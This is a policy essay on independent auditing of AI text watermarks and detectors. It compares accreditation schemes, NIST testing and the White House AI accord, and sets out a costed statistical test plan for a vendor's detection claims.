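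Their independence rules go beyond limits on fees and shareholdings. Auditors would disclose all financial relationships. They would also wait before moving to a company they might have audited, and company staff would wait before becoming auditors. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The auditor would also choose what to measure, instead of only confirming the company's own tests.

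An accreditation programme would certify auditors, with endorsements for specialities that could include watermarks. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to oversee the programme, modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The harm to a student wrongly accused because of a detector's error doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. But the auditors would also check whether a company follows the regulations that apply to it, so they could examine a watermark to see whether it complies with Article 50.

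### Evaluators' rules and licensed verifiers

AEF-1 is a more modest, voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, access and openness about its methods. A common minimum helps evaluators negotiate, because a vendor that rejects one evaluator's terms can't easily find another respected evaluator that accepts less. A buyer can't tell from compliance with AEF-1 whether the evaluator tested enough passages.

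California's SB 813 would give the state a larger role. As introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, the bill would have the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. The attorney general could revoke the licence of a body that lost its independence or let its methods become outdated. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Later state bills call the certifying bodies independent verification organisations.

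The legal defence gives developers a strong reason to take part. But the developer would choose and pay the verifier, so verifiers might compete on leniency, as credit rating agencies have. The defence would also suit AI detectors poorly. In the experiments on credence goods, liability did more than anything else to keep sellers honest, and a legislature that copied this model for detectors would weaken liability. The legislature could keep the licences and leave out the defence.

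### Government laboratories

NIST, the American standards agency, has tested face recognition software since 2000. Vendors submit their programs for free, and NIST runs them on its own computers with photographs it keeps secret, then publishes the error rates under each vendor's name. NIST doesn't approve or reject any product, but a bad result is hard to explain to customers.

This would suit forensic detectors well, and NIST has already run research trials of software that detects AI text. A watermark detector is harder to test this way, because the vendor would have to hand over its secret key. It could send a copy with a test key, but the result would be evidence about the method, not the detector customers use. Face recognition tests have a similar gap, since the program a vendor submits may differ from the one it sells. NIST could avoid both problems by sending text to the live detector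 through ordinary customers' accounts.

NIST and its Canadian partner use private laboratories to test encryption products. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, but NIST accredits the laboratories, and government reviewers check each report before they issue a certificate. A marking authority could adopt this arrangement without hiring many testers, and could improve on it by assigning the laboratories itself.

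### One detector for several vendors

The EU's Code of Practice lets vendors meet its interoperability requirement with a shared detector. The participating vendors would presumably appoint the detector's operator, pay it and decide whether to replace it.

Combining detectors also raises the false alarm rate if a flag from any one of them counts. If ten vendors' detectors check each essay, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of human writing independently of the others, the chance that at least one flags a given human essay is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. A shared detector therefore needs its own published error rate, measured by someone other than the participating vendors.

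### The White House Accord

The newest scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

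- controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems on their own. They do not cover watermarks or detectors. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

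*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim to" hold the board committee's first review by the same day. An auditor hired on 31 December may therefore have to wait a month for the standards, which the company will write. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

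It is also unclear who the auditors will be. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the commitment to hire one but gives no names. Obvious candidates include the evaluators already working at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic chose for outside safety evaluations ten days before the signing (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Anthropic's products. Nothing suggests that this has affected an evaluation, but Arthur Andersen likewise combined auditing with consulting at Enron.

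The accord has no rule against it. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that audits technology companies, points out that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) is a firm reviewing controls it helped design. She sells the accredited audits she recommends, but she is right about the gap. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, complains more broadly that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

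The four layers are still sensible, and a company could extend them to its watermark by adding one line to the auditor's contract.

| Scheme | Who appoints the auditor | Who pays | Who accredits | Who can remove the auditor | Are watermarks and detectors covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Probably the company, on standard terms | Undecided | A new accreditation programme | The "auditor of auditors" | Only through rules such as Article 50 |
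| AEF-1 | Company and evaluator agree | By agreement | Nobody | Either side, by ending the work | Possibly |
| SB 813, as introduced | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer | The attorney general | The attorney general | Not its focus |
| NIST's face recognition tests | NIST does the testing | Taxpayers | Nobody | The government | No, but NIST could copy the method |
| Shared detector | The vendors | The vendors | Nobody yet | The vendors | Yes |
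| White House Accord | Each company | Each company | Nobody | Each company | No |

None of the six combines an auditor the vendor didn't choose with a duty to examine watermarks.

### Five requirements

Nemecek and colleagues start from the watermark and ask what evidence is missing. They arrive at five requirements, and a vendor can meet only the first two on its own.

| Requirement | Can the vendor meet it alone? | Who else is needed |
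|---|---|---|
| Matched outputs with and without the watermark, and a detector that shows its score | Yes | – |
| Disclosure of the watermark's settings, including any cutoff and how much output falls below it | Yes | – |
| Accredited audits of the keys, with published error rates and a way to dispute a verdict | No | An accreditor and auditors |
| A shared test protocol, with results by language and type of content | No | A standards body or the European Commission |
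| A common way to query every vendor's detector and get a score | No | The other vendors |

A vendor could start the first two this month. But an outsider should supply the prompts for the matched outputs, because otherwise the vendor could publish only the pairs that look best.

The fourth requirement may have to be imposed by law. Article 50(7) lets the Commission impose common rules on marking and detection if it finds the voluntary Code inadequate. The Commission found the Code adequate in July, so it is unlikely to do this soon. NIST has published guidance on evaluating watermarks, but in September Nemecek and colleagues judged that neither route had yet produced a protocol specific enough to run.

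The fifth requires less than a shared detector does, because each vendor keeps its own key and scheme and only the form of the question and answer is common. Nemecek and colleagues point out that after someone edits a file, its signed metadata and text watermark can contradict each other, so such an interface should also show a buyer which to believe.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a vendor advertises that its text watermark is reliably detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate and does not encode the user's identity. The regulator first requires the vendor to specify which text the claim covers and what "reliably" means. The vendor replies that the claim covers English prose of at least 400 tokens, and that the detector finds at least 80% of unedited passages.

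In this example a public authority runs the scheme and a levy on vendors pays for it. The authority draws the testers at random from an accredited pool, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The tester submits the samples through ordinary customers' accounts, following a plan published before the test began.

**False positives.** At a claimed rate of 0.1%, a test of 3,000 clean texts doesn't allow a single flag, so a test of 10,000 is fairer to a good detector. A detector with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would flag ten on average, and would flag four or fewer only about 3% of the time. The authority can therefore set these rules:

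- With up to four flags, the claim stands.
- With five to 15, the vendor has to advertise the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. Ten flags would mean "below 0.17%".
- With 16 or more, which a detector as good as the claim would reach less than 5% of the time, the vendor withdraws the claim and warns everyone who uses the detector.

A detector with an actual false positive rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the claimed rate, passes this test 95% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.05% passes only 44% of the time. Vendors will learn to advertise a rate several times higher than their best estimate, which is good for anyone the detector might accuse.

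A vendor can change its detector the week after the test, so the tester also submits 1,000 new clean texts in each of the other three quarters. (Desai mentions a certificate for AI agents that already requires quarterly retesting.) If the detector flags four or more texts in a quarter, the tester runs a full test. That would happen about 2% of the time if the false-positive rate were still 0.1%, and 99% of the time if it had risen to 1%.

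**Detection.** The tester generates 500 marked passages. To support "at least 80%", the detector has to find about 416 of them, or 83%, because a detector with a true rate below 80% could still find 400 by luck. The tester also submits copies with 10% and 25% of the words replaced. The vendor promised nothing about altered passages, so these results don't count against the claim, but the authority publishes them.

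**User identity.** An accredited auditor visits the company, reads the code that assigns keys, and follows 300 randomly chosen live requests to see which key each uses. If all 300 use the shared key, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of requests use another. A vendor that wanted to trace one customer in 100,000 would easily pass that check, so reading the code matters more. This audit is at about level 2, and the report should state that it can't rule out deliberate concealment.

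| Part of the claim | Check | Responsible body | How often | If it fails | Effort per year (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false positives | 10,000 clean texts, then 1,000 a quarter | Tester drawn from the pool | Yearly, with three spot checks | A higher advertised rate, or withdrawal and a warning to users | 20 person-weeks |
| Reliably detected | 500 marked passages, unedited and edited | The same tester | Yearly | The vendor replaces "reliably" with the measured rate | 4 person-weeks |
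| No user identity | Key records, code and 300 live requests | Accredited auditor inside the firm | Yearly, and after any change to how keys are assigned | Withdrawal, notice to customers, referral to the data protection authority | 8 person-weeks |
| The auditors' own work | Back-check of a random tenth of the results | Second tester chosen by the authority | Yearly | Removal from the pool | 4 person-weeks |

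The last column is a rough estimate. For comparison, METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 27 person-weeks, and a key audit addresses a much narrower question. At an assumed €5,000 per person-week, the 36 weeks cost €180,000. The scheme also needs 13,000 new clean texts a year, each from a different writer, with permission and without names. If each text costs €5, they add €65,000, bringing the total to about €245,000 per vendor.

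Each additional language would need its own texts and might add €100,000. Testing all 24 official EU languages this thoroughly would cost about €2.5 million a year for one vendor, so most languages would get only a few hundred texts each.

A levy would probably need new legislation. Universities that already have access to a vendor's detector could pay for the first two checks now.

### How the scheme could fail

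If the authority applied all this to each of the 103 organisations that had signed the provider section of the Code by November, it would need about 3,700 person-weeks a year, or 84 people working full-time. The field has only a few hundred full-time safety evaluators, though many signatories use another firm's watermark and university statisticians could do much of the testing. NIST's encryption programme shows the effects of a shortage. In recent years vendors have waited more than a year for a certificate, and some customers have had to choose between a certified old version and a newer, uncertified one with its security holes fixed. The first sign of a shortage to watch for is long waiting times, and the second is the same few people signing most of the reports.

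An accreditor can also become too close to the firms it oversees. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the American board that inspects auditors and, between 2015 and 2017, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG employees then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges that included this conduct. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would have made the lists harder to obtain. One early sign of this closeness is an auditor whose work looks much better in announced inspections than in surprise ones. Another is an accreditor that has never removed anyone, even though back-checks keep finding errors.

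A test becomes less reliable when vendors learn what is in it, or when people start using AI in ways it doesn't cover. To detect the first problem, the tester can keep some old passages in each round and compare the detector's results on them with its results on new passages of similar difficulty. If the detector finds 95% of the old passages and 80% of the new, the vendor has probably tuned it for the test. Complaints can reveal the second problem. If half of them concern translated essays and the test has none, the test needs changing.

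Vendors will sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, but the grounds they give may get vaguer each year, from "the key itself" to "security-sensitive information". The authority can publish how many of the auditor's requests the vendor refuses. It can also decide beforehand that if the vendor withholds the evidence for a claim, the claim lapses and the vendor can't advertise it as verified.

### Objections from vendors

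Large vendors can afford the €245,000, which is about 13 minutes of sales for a company with €10 billion in turnover. A stronger objection than cost is that the money would do more good if vendors spent it on watermarks that survive editing, since far more AI text can go undetected because of lost watermarks than because of weak detectors. That may be true, but the tests on edited passages add very little to the cost, and they are the only part of the scheme that would show a regulator whether a vendor's watermark had become better at surviving edits.

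Vendors also worry that their keys will be stolen. A thief could forge the watermark on text the model never wrote, or remove it from text the model did write. Testers don't need to see the key to measure false positives and detection. The auditor inside the firm mainly needs to know which key each request uses, and can work on the vendor's own machines with labels in place of the keys themselves. Some risk remains, because the auditor will learn how the keys are stored. Detector scores are also a risk, because they help people remove a watermark by trial and error. Only accredited testers should see the scores, and the vendor should log every query.

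The strongest objection to this scheme is its cost to small firms. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would spend €245,000 on it, or 2.45% of turnover, which is nearly as much as its maximum fine of €300,000 for breaking Article 50. Desai, whose firm would profit from stricter rules, also warns that an expensive process would exclude small developers.

A levy proportional to revenue would solve part of the problem. Small firms can also make more modest claims, which need much less evidence. Under the same rule of at most four flags, 1,000 clean texts are enough to support a false-positive rate of 1%, and would cost about €5,000. The authority could test one in five small vendors each year, chosen at random, so all of them have a reason to be honest. Several firms that use the same watermark could share one test of the method, if someone checks that each has installed it with the same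 settings. A school that buys from a small vendor would still have weaker evidence than one that buys from Google, and should be slower to accuse anyone because of a flag.
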